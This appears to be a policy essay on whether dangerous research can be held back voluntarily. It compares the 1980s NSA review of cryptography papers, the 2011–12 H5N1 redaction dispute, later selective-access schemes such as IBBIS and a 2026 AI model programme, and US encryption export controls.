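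Reading proposals was a poor way to find dangerous research. The NSA had approved an earlier proposal from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to Stanford Magazine, the agency's historians later complained that his wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The complaint seems unfair, since Rivest could not have described a discovery he had not yet made.

On August 14, 1980, an NSF official phoned Adleman to say the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official said it was an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day and explained that the NSA wanted to fund the research itself. Adleman said he would not accept the agency's money in the circumstances. He feared it might classify his results and then cut off the funding if he objected. Rivest, who also had a proposal under review, said he was shocked.

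In December the NSF gave Adleman a grant that required him to report any result that might need classifying, and to delay publication for up to 60 days if the foundation chose to review it. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest, who received his grant in September 1981.

Wallerstein reports that MIT already sent the NSA all its cryptography results, at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT was willing to inform the agency but did not want to wait for permission. Other researchers accepted roughly this compromise soon afterwards.

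### From a failed bill to voluntary review

Inman would have preferred a law. He told *Science* in October 1978 that he wanted powers over cryptography like those the government had over nuclear research. But the NSA's internal history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was reluctant to limit academic freedom. Even if the bill had passed, it might not have survived a free-speech challenge.

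Inman had also been talking to universities, and those talks now mattered more. In May 1979 the American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, called a meeting that recommended setting up a Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included Davida, along with mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer.

The group worked with little information. Its members had no security clearances, so the NSA's lawyer asked them to assume that open research on cryptography could sometimes endanger the country. In May 1980 they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint based on that assumption, but postponed deciding whether they wanted one. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that the public members had not received a Justice Department opinion on the legality of such restraints, though other parties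 to the talks had had it for two years.

The group first considered making every author submit cryptography papers to the NSA. It rejected this, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it thought that researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. It recommended trying the following procedure:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which research areas it wants to see.
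2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. NSA staff promptly return each manuscript. If they want changes, deletions or a delay, they explain why as far as secrecy allows.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
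5. The author and the journal decide what to publish.

Davida refused to endorse even this voluntary procedure and wrote a minority report opposing all restraints. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to working systems. He had told the House committee that microprocessors let people turn an abstract idea into an encrypting machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. Davida was right that the line between theory and application was blurred, but Congress never made the review compulsory.

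By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two, and according to Wallerstein, both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. This is a good record, but it includes only papers whose authors chose to send them in, and it doesn't show how many authors didn't.

The NSA still had doubts. It disliked the precedent, and it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get out before anyone could react, because the journal and the agency received each paper at the same time.

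Wallerstein thought the system worked because of unusual conditions. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused any difficulty. The NSA also used cryptography itself and could understand the papers. Inman had testified in 1980 that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea outsiders had published, usually years earlier. If so, his staff could judge most papers quickly. Wallerstein warned that other fields of science did not share these advantages.

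Boak gave a similar account from inside the agency. He told his audience in 1981 that restraint would probably depend more on the good will of influential academics than on law or money. He found university administrators more willing to cooperate than the "young Turk" professors who saw academic freedom as absolute.

### How the review broke down

By 1989 Merkle, one of the two students who had stood silently on the stage at Cornell, worked at a Xerox research centre in California. He had written a paper on encryption that ran quickly on computers without special hardware. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Merkle gave copies to several colleagues for comment, and that Xerox showed the paper to officials when it sought an export licence for a program. Xerox withheld the paper. Its executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish, but an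 NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it.

One of the reviewers was unhappy about this and passed a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. On July 13 Gilmore posted the full text on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, which carried it to more than 8,000 sites. He also offered printed copies for $10. He noted in his announcement (Gilmore 1989, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*) that Xerox had distributed copies for months, without conditions, before the NSA heard of the paper. He had heard that the NSA had threatened to stop doing business with Xerox. Xerox's head of research called the refusal a business decision that had nothing to do with NSA pressure.

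The authorities had no grounds to charge Gilmore, and Xerox chose not to sue. Merkle sent the sites a short letter saying he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

The author, his employer and most of the people with copies had held back, but one reader disagreed and released the paper. The NSA had also heard of it too late, after copies had gone out to colleagues. A review that begins at that point depends on everyone with a copy holding back, including people the reviewers don't know about.

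The Merkle affair probably didn't end the review system by itself. Markoff found that many universities and companies still cooperated in 1989, and the NSA said it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received. Inman later recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because people had found so many new uses for cryptography. That explanation fits Wallerstein's conditions, since the field was no longer a small circle of colleagues. By the 1990s the main dispute was over exports of encryption software.

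### Two discoveries that stayed secret

Some work stayed secret much longer than Merkle's paper did. By 1974, IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed what became the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher for unclassified data, to resist it. The NSA already knew of the method, and after discussions with the agency, IBM kept quiet about it. Eli Biham and RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed IBM's earlier discovery in 1994.

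IBM, a private company, kept an important result quiet for about 16 years, which is the best evidence here that voluntary restraint can last. Restraint was easy in some ways because only a small team knew, IBM could sell its products without publishing the method, and its own cipher was safe.

The silence did hurt other designers. In a 1989 paper proposing two ciphers and a related tool for checking whether files had changed, Merkle regretted that the design criteria for part of the government standard were still secret. In 1991 Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to find weaknesses in one of his ciphers and in the checking tool. Merkle might have avoided these weaknesses if IBM had published what it knew.

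Britain's code-breaking agency, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), was less successful. One of its employees, James Ellis, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another the following year. GCHQ kept this secret, but Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976 and the MIT team announced RSA in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

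The GCHQ staff kept their secret for 27 years, but they were government employees under secrecy rules, so their silence is weak evidence of how volunteers would behave. It also couldn't stop anyone else from having the same idea. Once computers began to communicate over networks, many people noticed the problem that public-key cryptography solves, whereas far fewer outsiders were studying how to attack modern ciphers. This may be why outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography after about six years but took 16 to rediscover the secret method of attack, though two cases are too few to be sure.

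### Classify the research or leave it open

While the NSA was trying voluntary review, federal officials were debating what to do about university research in general, because they feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American campuses. A National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage. Wallerstein's study is an appendix to the panel's report.

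The Corson panel wanted most university research to be unrestricted and a small part to be classified. It allowed for a narrow grey area between the two, in which the government might, for example, ask to see manuscripts before publication. Research belonged there only if it met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from science to application. The work had to have direct military uses or involve dual-use production techniques. Transferring it had to be likely to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls.

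President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) set a simpler rule in September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the research. Agencies may not add other restrictions unless a statute provides for them, so export law still applies.

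The main advantage of NSDD-189 is that an official has to make a decision and take responsibility for it. An agency can't simply hint that a professor would be wise to keep quiet. But the directive would not have protected Merkle's paper, which came from a company laboratory, and it doesn't cover an AI model that a company trains with private money.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

AI companies recently faced a similar choice about cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses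 did not affect the newer federal standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had published another discovery, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of those newer standards. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that a newly formed group of independent cryptographers believed the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. Publishing that result while withholding weaknesses in systems now in use seems sensible. NSA reviewers once drew the same kind of distinction between papers, but here the discoverers drew it themselves, in consultation with the government.

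The details remain secret so far, but rumours spread before the companies were ready. In November Anthropic discussed its theoretical attack with outside researchers at a closed meeting at MIT. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026), an Anthropic researcher's cryptic post on X then fed rumours that the company had broken encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that AI labs almost certainly had unpublished "bombshells".

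On December 2 the NSA confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use, but it did not say which systems. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks might be vulnerable within days. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That advice is reasonable but hard to follow once an agency has publicly confirmed that undisclosed findings exist.

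The confirmation may also have shortened the time the weaknesses will stay secret. Other researchers now know there is something to find, and two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third probably could too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

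Silence can still be useful if it lasts until people replace the affected systems. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Others will take longer, because some equipment keeps the same built-in protections for its working life. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis had no comparable end point.

| Case | Who decided | Who knew | How long the details stayed secret |
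|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ and public-key cryptography | The agency | Government staff | About six years for the idea and four for the first practical system |
| IBM and differential cryptanalysis | IBM, after talking to the NSA | IBM's designers and the NSA | About 16 years |
| Merkle's paper | Xerox, which said that the NSA had objected | Colleagues, reviewers and officials | Months |
| The 2026 weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, after consulting the government | The two companies and the government | Still secret in early December 2026 |

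The 2026 case is only modest evidence that AI developers would hold back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI could announce their discoveries without the details and so keep much of the credit, whereas an academic who stays silent may lose it. Neither company sells codebreaking methods, but a company that withholds a model's weights may lose users to a competitor.

We also don't know how free the choice was. Newsroom America says Reuters reported that the NSA is weighing limits on cryptography research. If that is right, the companies had reason to show they could be trusted without a new rule.

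### What would show that AI developers can hold back

The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a planned release of a model's weights because reviewers objected, even though the delay hurt the company and it faced no threat of an export ban or other penalty. It would be better still if a competitor with a similar model then held back too, since a single refusal could undo everyone else's restraint, as Gilmore showed.

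The voluntary scheme that President Trump set up in June 2026 could begin to supply such evidence if the government published its results, especially how many models developers submitted, how often reviewers objected and what the developers changed. The NSA's record of 46 papers and two objections is helpful because it includes figures of this kind. A better record would also count the capable models that developers released without submitting them.

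Wallerstein's conditions suggest that a review system built on personal trust has to be small. AI as a whole is far too large for that, but only a few companies can train the largest models, and a review limited to those companies might be small enough to work. The reviewers would also have to show that they understood the models, for instance by finding a danger the developer had missed. And they would need to see a model before the company gave its weights to outside testers or business partners, because Xerox had lost track of Merkle's paper before the NSA read it.

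Foreign developers would also have to hold back, or at least take a while to catch up. Otherwise an American company that had agreed to wait once would be less likely to agree again.

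## Can details be kept to those who need them? The H5N1 papers

The cryptographers who sent papers to the NSA could publish them, change them or withhold them. The NSABB's request to the two flu teams was more complicated because someone had to get the omitted details to approved readers. Both teams reluctantly agreed, and their journals postponed publication. The plan failed within months because officials could not find a lawful and workable way to share the details with those readers.

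### How the papers reached the board

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research. According to a *Nature* article republished in *Scientific American* as *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the panel wanted experiments on how the virus might become able to spread from person to person. The NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both teams found that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

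Almost nobody had prepared for that result. Robert Webster, a virologist on the 2006 panel, recalled that its members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface". In 2007 the NSABB advised the government to help institutions report risky projects early, but little came of it because scientists resisted the extra procedures. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013), a report for Congress, found that the NIH did not know its grantees' results could be misused until the grantees submitted their manuscripts.

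Fouchier, working in the Netherlands, sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka, working in the United States, sent his to the British journal *Nature*. Both papers therefore had to cross a border before publication, which later gave export officials a say.

On October 12, 2011, eight members of the board began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The other members soon joined in, and over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On November 21 they recommended redaction. The board, which first met in 2005, had never before asked for such a restriction. Its acting chairman, Paul Keim, later testified that members were unanimous against publishing the papers in full but split over releasing redacted versions.

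The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the NIH, made the advice public on December 20 and passed it to the authors and journals. HHS had no power to enforce the advice. Gottron and Shea note that it had tried once before to discourage a journal from publishing a paper that raised security concerns, and had failed.

Board members explained their reasoning in an article reprinted with the official statements in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). They thought that most of the public benefit would come from knowing that H5N1 could spread between mammals, since governments could then prepare, and that the details would mainly add to the danger.

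One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had feared that redaction would be a slippery slope. He changed his mind because the experiments looked too easy to repeat. Their apparent ease is a good reason to worry about publication, but it also suggests that other laboratories could have got the same result without the papers.

### The pause and the Geneva meeting

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on any work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies that did or funded such research joined the pause. The researchers later extended the pause and ended it in January 2013.

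The pause compares well with the NSA's review of cryptography papers as an example of voluntary restraint. The field was small, the researchers had proposed the terms themselves, and the pause also bound their main funder. But they expected to resume, and a year's pause sets a laboratory back much less than never publishing its results.

The World Health Organization (WHO) used the time to hold a meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17. Its 22 participants included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of each paper. They preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health needs were urgent.

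The WHO's report makes two main objections to redaction. The first is that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details because the teams had used familiar methods. That is true of experts, but redaction was also meant to stop less skilled people, and Gottron and Shea point out that publication might let them repeat work they could not have devised. The second objection, which proved more serious, is that nobody had a practical way to share the details selectively.

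Most people at the meeting were academic flu researchers, so their preference for openness was not surprising. HHS said afterwards that it stood by its December position. But the NIH asked both teams to revise their papers to reflect what they had explained in Geneva, and then asked the NSABB to review them again.

### Why the board reversed itself

The board met at the NIH on March 29 and 30. Its members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts, then heard from the researchers, health officials and intelligence analysts. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

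The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The majority no longer thought the papers would let someone misuse the research in the near term. They had also heard new evidence, much of it unpublished, that knowing how the virus had changed might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They feared other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

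Part of the change came from clearer writing. In *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?*, Yong (2012) reported Fouchier's explanation that board members had misunderstood how lethal his virus was. Ferrets that caught it through the air had not died, which the first version of the paper included but did not make plain. Fouchier had felt unable to correct the public misunderstanding while his paper was under review. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against the papers if they had come back unrevised.

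Secrecy therefore made the review worse. For months, newspapers and some of the board's members believed the virus was deadlier in ferrets than the data showed, and the person best placed to correct them thought he was not allowed to.

A classified briefing also had a large effect. At a hearing in April, Keim said it left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while refusing to publish would probably have bad political consequences (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). He admitted that the members, mostly academic scientists, had to take this largely on faith. They could not examine the evidence behind the assessment because it was classified at a higher level than the briefing.

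The government had also just announced a policy for identifying risky research projects early. Keim told reporters that this affected his view of the papers, because he had always worried most about what the next experiment might be. This is an odd reason to publish the current papers unless he thought the board would be consulted earlier on future projects.

Finally, the board no longer had its preferred option. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said that in the first review the government had led members to expect a way to share the details with people who needed them. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) quotes him as saying that in March officials told them this "wouldn't be possible". That left the board to recommend publishing everything or nothing.

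The board did not rank its reasons, but this one probably mattered a lot. The majority that voted for publication also urged the government to develop a secure way of sharing sensitive findings, and said that the need for one had "never been more apparent". Keim and several colleagues still thought in May that controlled access would have been the best outcome. The reversal suggests that a board without a middle option will tend to choose openness, at least when the danger is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that the original alarm was foolish, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that.

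HHS accepted the new advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22.

### The dissenters' complaints

The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper thought it would directly help someone misuse the research in the near term. They doubted that his virus was any less harmful than ordinary H5N1. They also expected little immediate benefit, because the systems for monitoring bird flu were too slow to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The virus might mutate differently in the wild than in the laboratory, so looking for the published mutations could even distract people from more important signs.

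Some of them also objected to the way the NIH had run the meeting. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, complained in a leaked letter to the agency that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives a detailed account, though Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. The experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and he said that nobody who monitored the virus on the front line had tested the claims about public health. He called the security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard, partly because it ignored the risk that careless scientists would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

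Another dissenter, David Relman of Stanford University, said he had too little time to assess new data that no one had yet peer reviewed.

The NIH's Amy Patterson rejected most of this in her own letter, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had not commented on it, and that the agency had no record of his suggesting other experts. She also said officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented the people who monitor and control the virus, and that many members had told her they found the security briefing thorough.

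Her reply weakens the charge that the NIH rigged the meeting, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Keim conceded to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the list of witnesses was biased, because the main ones were researchers who wanted to publish their work. He thought the board could allow for that because scientists are used to questioning one another's data, and its members had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. His argument is reasonable for the biology but less reassuring about the intelligence, which the members could not question in the same way.

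The NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it had paid for both studies, managed the board's staff, and funded some of the board members' research. Imperiale admitted that the danger of offending a funder had crossed his mind, though he said he voted for both papers out of conviction. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". He was probably right, but reviewers shouldn't have to worry about losing funding over how they vote.

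### Why nobody built the system

In December 2011 the government said it was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need. By the end of March it had given up on doing so for these papers. The official records describe several obstacles, most of them legal or diplomatic rather than technical.

Export rules created the strangest problem. Basic research is normally exempt from export control, but Alice Gast, the president of Lehigh University, told WRVO that the exemption lasts only as long as researchers share their results openly. Once the two teams agreed to limit who could see the details, American and Dutch export controls applied, and it became illegal to send the details freely even to the people who needed them.

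Gottron and Shea describe the same problem for future projects. If the government makes funding conditional on a security review before publication, the work no longer counts as fundamental research under the export rules. The laboratory might then need a licence before its own foreign staff could take part.

For the March meeting, the American and Dutch governments issued special licences so that foreign experts could read the revised papers, in printed copies that they had to return. Selective access therefore worked for a few dozen people in a closed room. But H5N1 had infected people in at least 15 countries, and a useful system would have had to send details repeatedly to health laboratories in many of them and let staff keep and use the material.

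Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that the export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system quickly. *Nature*'s account doesn't give his reasoning, but a health ministry is a public body, so if it held the details, anyone might be able to demand a copy.

Nobody had agreed on who should receive the details either. Participants at the Geneva meeting asked what criteria applicants would have to meet, which organisation would decide, how it would deliver the material securely, and whether recipients could keep it confidential. The WHO's report answers none of these questions and says that a lasting system would need international agreement on them, and on who would be liable if something went wrong. Gottron and Shea add that somebody would have to store the information, vet researchers who entered the field later, and punish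 people who passed the details on. A scientist who built on the restricted findings would also presumably reveal some of them in the next paper.

The countries that supplied the virus also had a claim to the details. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had agreed that countries would share samples of dangerous flu viruses and that those who received the samples would share the benefits of studying them. To officials in a country such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redaction sounded like a decision to withhold those benefits. Such countries could have responded by sharing fewer samples, which would have made everyone less safe.

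Classifying the papers would have made all this worse, because it would have shut out most of the foreign health officials the board wanted to help. Classification is the method NSDD-189 prescribes when fundamental research needs protection.

Each of these problems might have been solvable with more time. The WHO meeting rejected redaction partly because it thought health agencies needed the details urgently. The dissenters on the NSABB doubted that the need was urgent, and so did Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. He told the Senate hearing that monitoring systems analysed very little genetic data in real time, and that officials would respond to an outbreak in poultry by culling the birds whatever the data showed. If he was right, the government could have delayed the papers for another year while it negotiated a system, provided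 it could persuade two journals to wait.

No such system followed soon. Patterson wrote in April 2012 that work on one was continuing. Nearly a year later, Gottron and Shea could say only that enough federal money might overcome the obstacles. They suggested that the government could learn from how it already vets scientists who want to handle dangerous pathogens. The editors of *Nature* said they would not again consider redacting key details or limiting access to them, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system for findings too dangerous to publish.

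### The Dutch export licence

The American government's approval did not free Fouchier to publish. In March 2012 the Netherlands was considering whether it could block his paper with export controls, and *Science* promised to consult the Dutch government, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). In early April, Fouchier apologised at a meeting in London for being unable to discuss his work in detail.

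Fouchier had not yet sent *Science* the revised manuscript. He told a reporter that once he formally submitted it, the journal would have a constitutional right to print it, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this. The export rules therefore applied at the last moment when a restriction could still work, before the text reached a publisher that Dutch law did not bind. Fouchier and his lawyers believed the work was basic research and needed no licence.

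After a meeting with the government later that month, he applied for a licence under protest and received it within days. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. It read the exemption for basic research narrowly and held that his paper fell outside it. In July 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

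The licence delayed one paper by a few weeks and removed nothing from it. The uncertainty may have mattered more, because after three years of litigation a Dutch virologist with a similar result still could not be sure it was legal to send it to a foreign journal. The case also shows that one country can't decide on selective access by itself if the work involves another. The text of Fouchier's paper was in Rotterdam, but American money had paid for his experiments and American editors wanted to publish it.

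### Later attempts at selective access

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Its discoverers at the California Department of Public Health left out the genetic sequence because there was no known antitoxin. They planned to release the sequence once a treatment existed.

This was a much easier case than H5N1. One laboratory had made the discovery, no outbreak was under way, and few health agencies needed the sequence to do their jobs. The authors had also named a condition for ending the secrecy, which the NSABB never did. But the restriction made it harder for other scientists to check whether the toxin was as new and untreatable as it seemed. Federal scientists later tested it and reported in 2015, after the sequence had become public, that an existing antitoxin worked,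 so the secrecy had guarded against a danger that was already treatable. The withholding probably did little harm.

A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 used a more durable arrangement. Researchers led by a team at Microsoft studied the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing, though the improved versions still missed some designs.

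The published paper explains the problem but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, holds these and sorts them into tiers by how much harm they could do. Applicants must say who they are and why they want the material, and if IBBIS approves them, they must accept conditions on how they use the material. The arrangement also provides money to keep the service running and allows IBBIS to release material that is no longer sensitive.

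This arrangement answers most of the questions the Geneva meeting left open in 2012. A named organisation decides who gets the data, using criteria it set in advance. Because it is private, it is less exposed to freedom-of-information requests than a health ministry, though a public university that received the data might not be. The researchers had time to set this up because the makers of the screening software, who needed the findings most urgently, already had them. It is too early to say whether recipients will keep the material confidential, and a leak might go unnoticed for years.

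Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, applies selective access to a model. Chosen defenders can use Anthropic's Mythos models to find and repair security holes before attackers have equally capable tools. These defenders include large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used open-source software. The models stay hosted, so Anthropic can watch for misuse and end a partner's access.

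A company that Anthropic removes from Glasswing can no longer use the model, whereas a health official who had read the flu papers' missing methods could not have unlearned them. This is a large advantage, but the company keeps whatever the model has already found, and a list of unrepaired security holes is dangerous in itself.

Glasswing has a weakness that the NSABB would have recognised. Anthropic chooses which defenders take part, and a small software firm or hospital left out may need help just as badly. The programme also works only while attackers lack a substitute, and Vidoc's and Aisle's results with older models suggest that attackers may already have one.

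| Case | What stayed restricted | Who chose the recipients | What it needed in order to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Experimental details | Nobody, because governments never agreed | A lawful way to send the details abroad, and an accepted list of recipients |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | A genetic sequence | The discoverers | A single source, few people with an urgent need, and a condition for release |
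| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | Sensitive data and code | IBBIS | A trusted third party with money and rules, and recipients who keep the material private |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Use of the Mythos models | Anthropic | Weights that stay on controlled servers, and no equivalent model in attackers' hands |

### What publishing the weights changes

Selective access to a model depends on someone being able to refuse requests. While a model is hosted, its developer can refuse particular customers or questions. Once the weights are public, the developer can still offer a vetted service, but anyone it turns away can use the public weights instead.

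Redaction also doesn't help as long as developers lack a dependable way to remove a dangerous capability. A developer could publish a description of a model, its test results and some of its training methods while withholding the weights, but then the model would not be open-weight.

A developer could instead give the weights to a few approved researchers under contract, much as IBBIS does with its data. The experts at the NSABB's meeting handed back their printed copies at the end. But someone who returns a drive containing the weights may have copied it first, so the developer would probably want the researchers to work on computers it controls.

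Selective access can still be useful before a release. A company could let defenders use a model for several months to find and repair weaknesses before releasing the weights. This head start would end on the day of publication, so the company would have to decide beforehand how much repair is enough and be willing to postpone the release if the defenders had not finished.

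## Do export licences work when others can supply the same thing? Encryption software

Export rules delayed Fouchier's paper by a few weeks. American officials restricted encryption software for much longer, and they kept doing so in the 1990s while companies in about thirty other countries sold their own encryption.

### Software on the Munitions List

Until the end of 1996, US law treated most encryption software as a munition. The State Department kept a list of items it considered military, and anyone who wanted to send one abroad needed a licence. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the list covered software that could keep information secret, as well as technical know-how about it. Officials even applied it to programs that contained no encryption but let users plug it in. For years, Americans needed a temporary export licence to take encryption software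 on a business trip. The government promised in February 1994 to drop that requirement and did so two years later.

Companies much preferred to have their products on the Commerce Department's separate list of dual-use goods. Commerce had to decide on a licence within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could get something equivalent elsewhere, and an exporter could challenge its decision before a judge. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign suppliers, and no court could review its licensing decisions. The NSA advised the State Department on whether an export would harm national security.

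According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less of the world's traffic. How much time the controls gained is therefore a fairer test of them than whether encryption spread in the end.

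The rules had exceptions. Banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American companies could usually get licences for their own foreign offices. For mass-market software, the government and the Software Publishers Association agreed in 1992 that a product could move to the more lenient Commerce list if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

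### What a key length means

A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, that locks and unlocks a message. Someone without the key can try every possible one until the message makes sense. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit key.

In January 1996, a student at MIT used one $83,000 graphics computer to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every possible key. At that speed, searching for longer keys would take the following times.

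| Key length | Possible keys | Time for that computer to try them all | Time for a million such computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | About a second |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years | About a day |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | About 1.3 × 10¹⁹ years |

A million graphics computers would have cost $83 billion, though an agency could have built special-purpose machines for much less. A 56-bit key was therefore safe from a student but perhaps not from a government, while no amount of money would have been enough to guess a 128-bit key.

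Amateurs could break encryption held to the 40-bit limit even before the MIT demonstration. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to decrypt an order form sent through Netscape's web browser. The name and address on the form were fictitious, but real customers relied on the same encryption.

The exportable products could also use public-key encryption, generally with keys of up to 512 bits. That length isn't comparable with the others, because an attacker breaks public-key encryption by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every possible key. A 512-bit public key was also weak, and became a problem again in 2015.

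### Pretty Good Privacy

Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In June 1991 somebody else posted it to Usenet, the network Gilmore had used two years earlier to release Merkle's paper. Zimmermann said people should not download the program outside the United States, but nothing stopped them. His lawyer later said Zimmermann had never intentionally exported it but "gave it to friends" and wanted people to pass it around, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

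By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. By then PGP was one of the most widely used programs for secure email.

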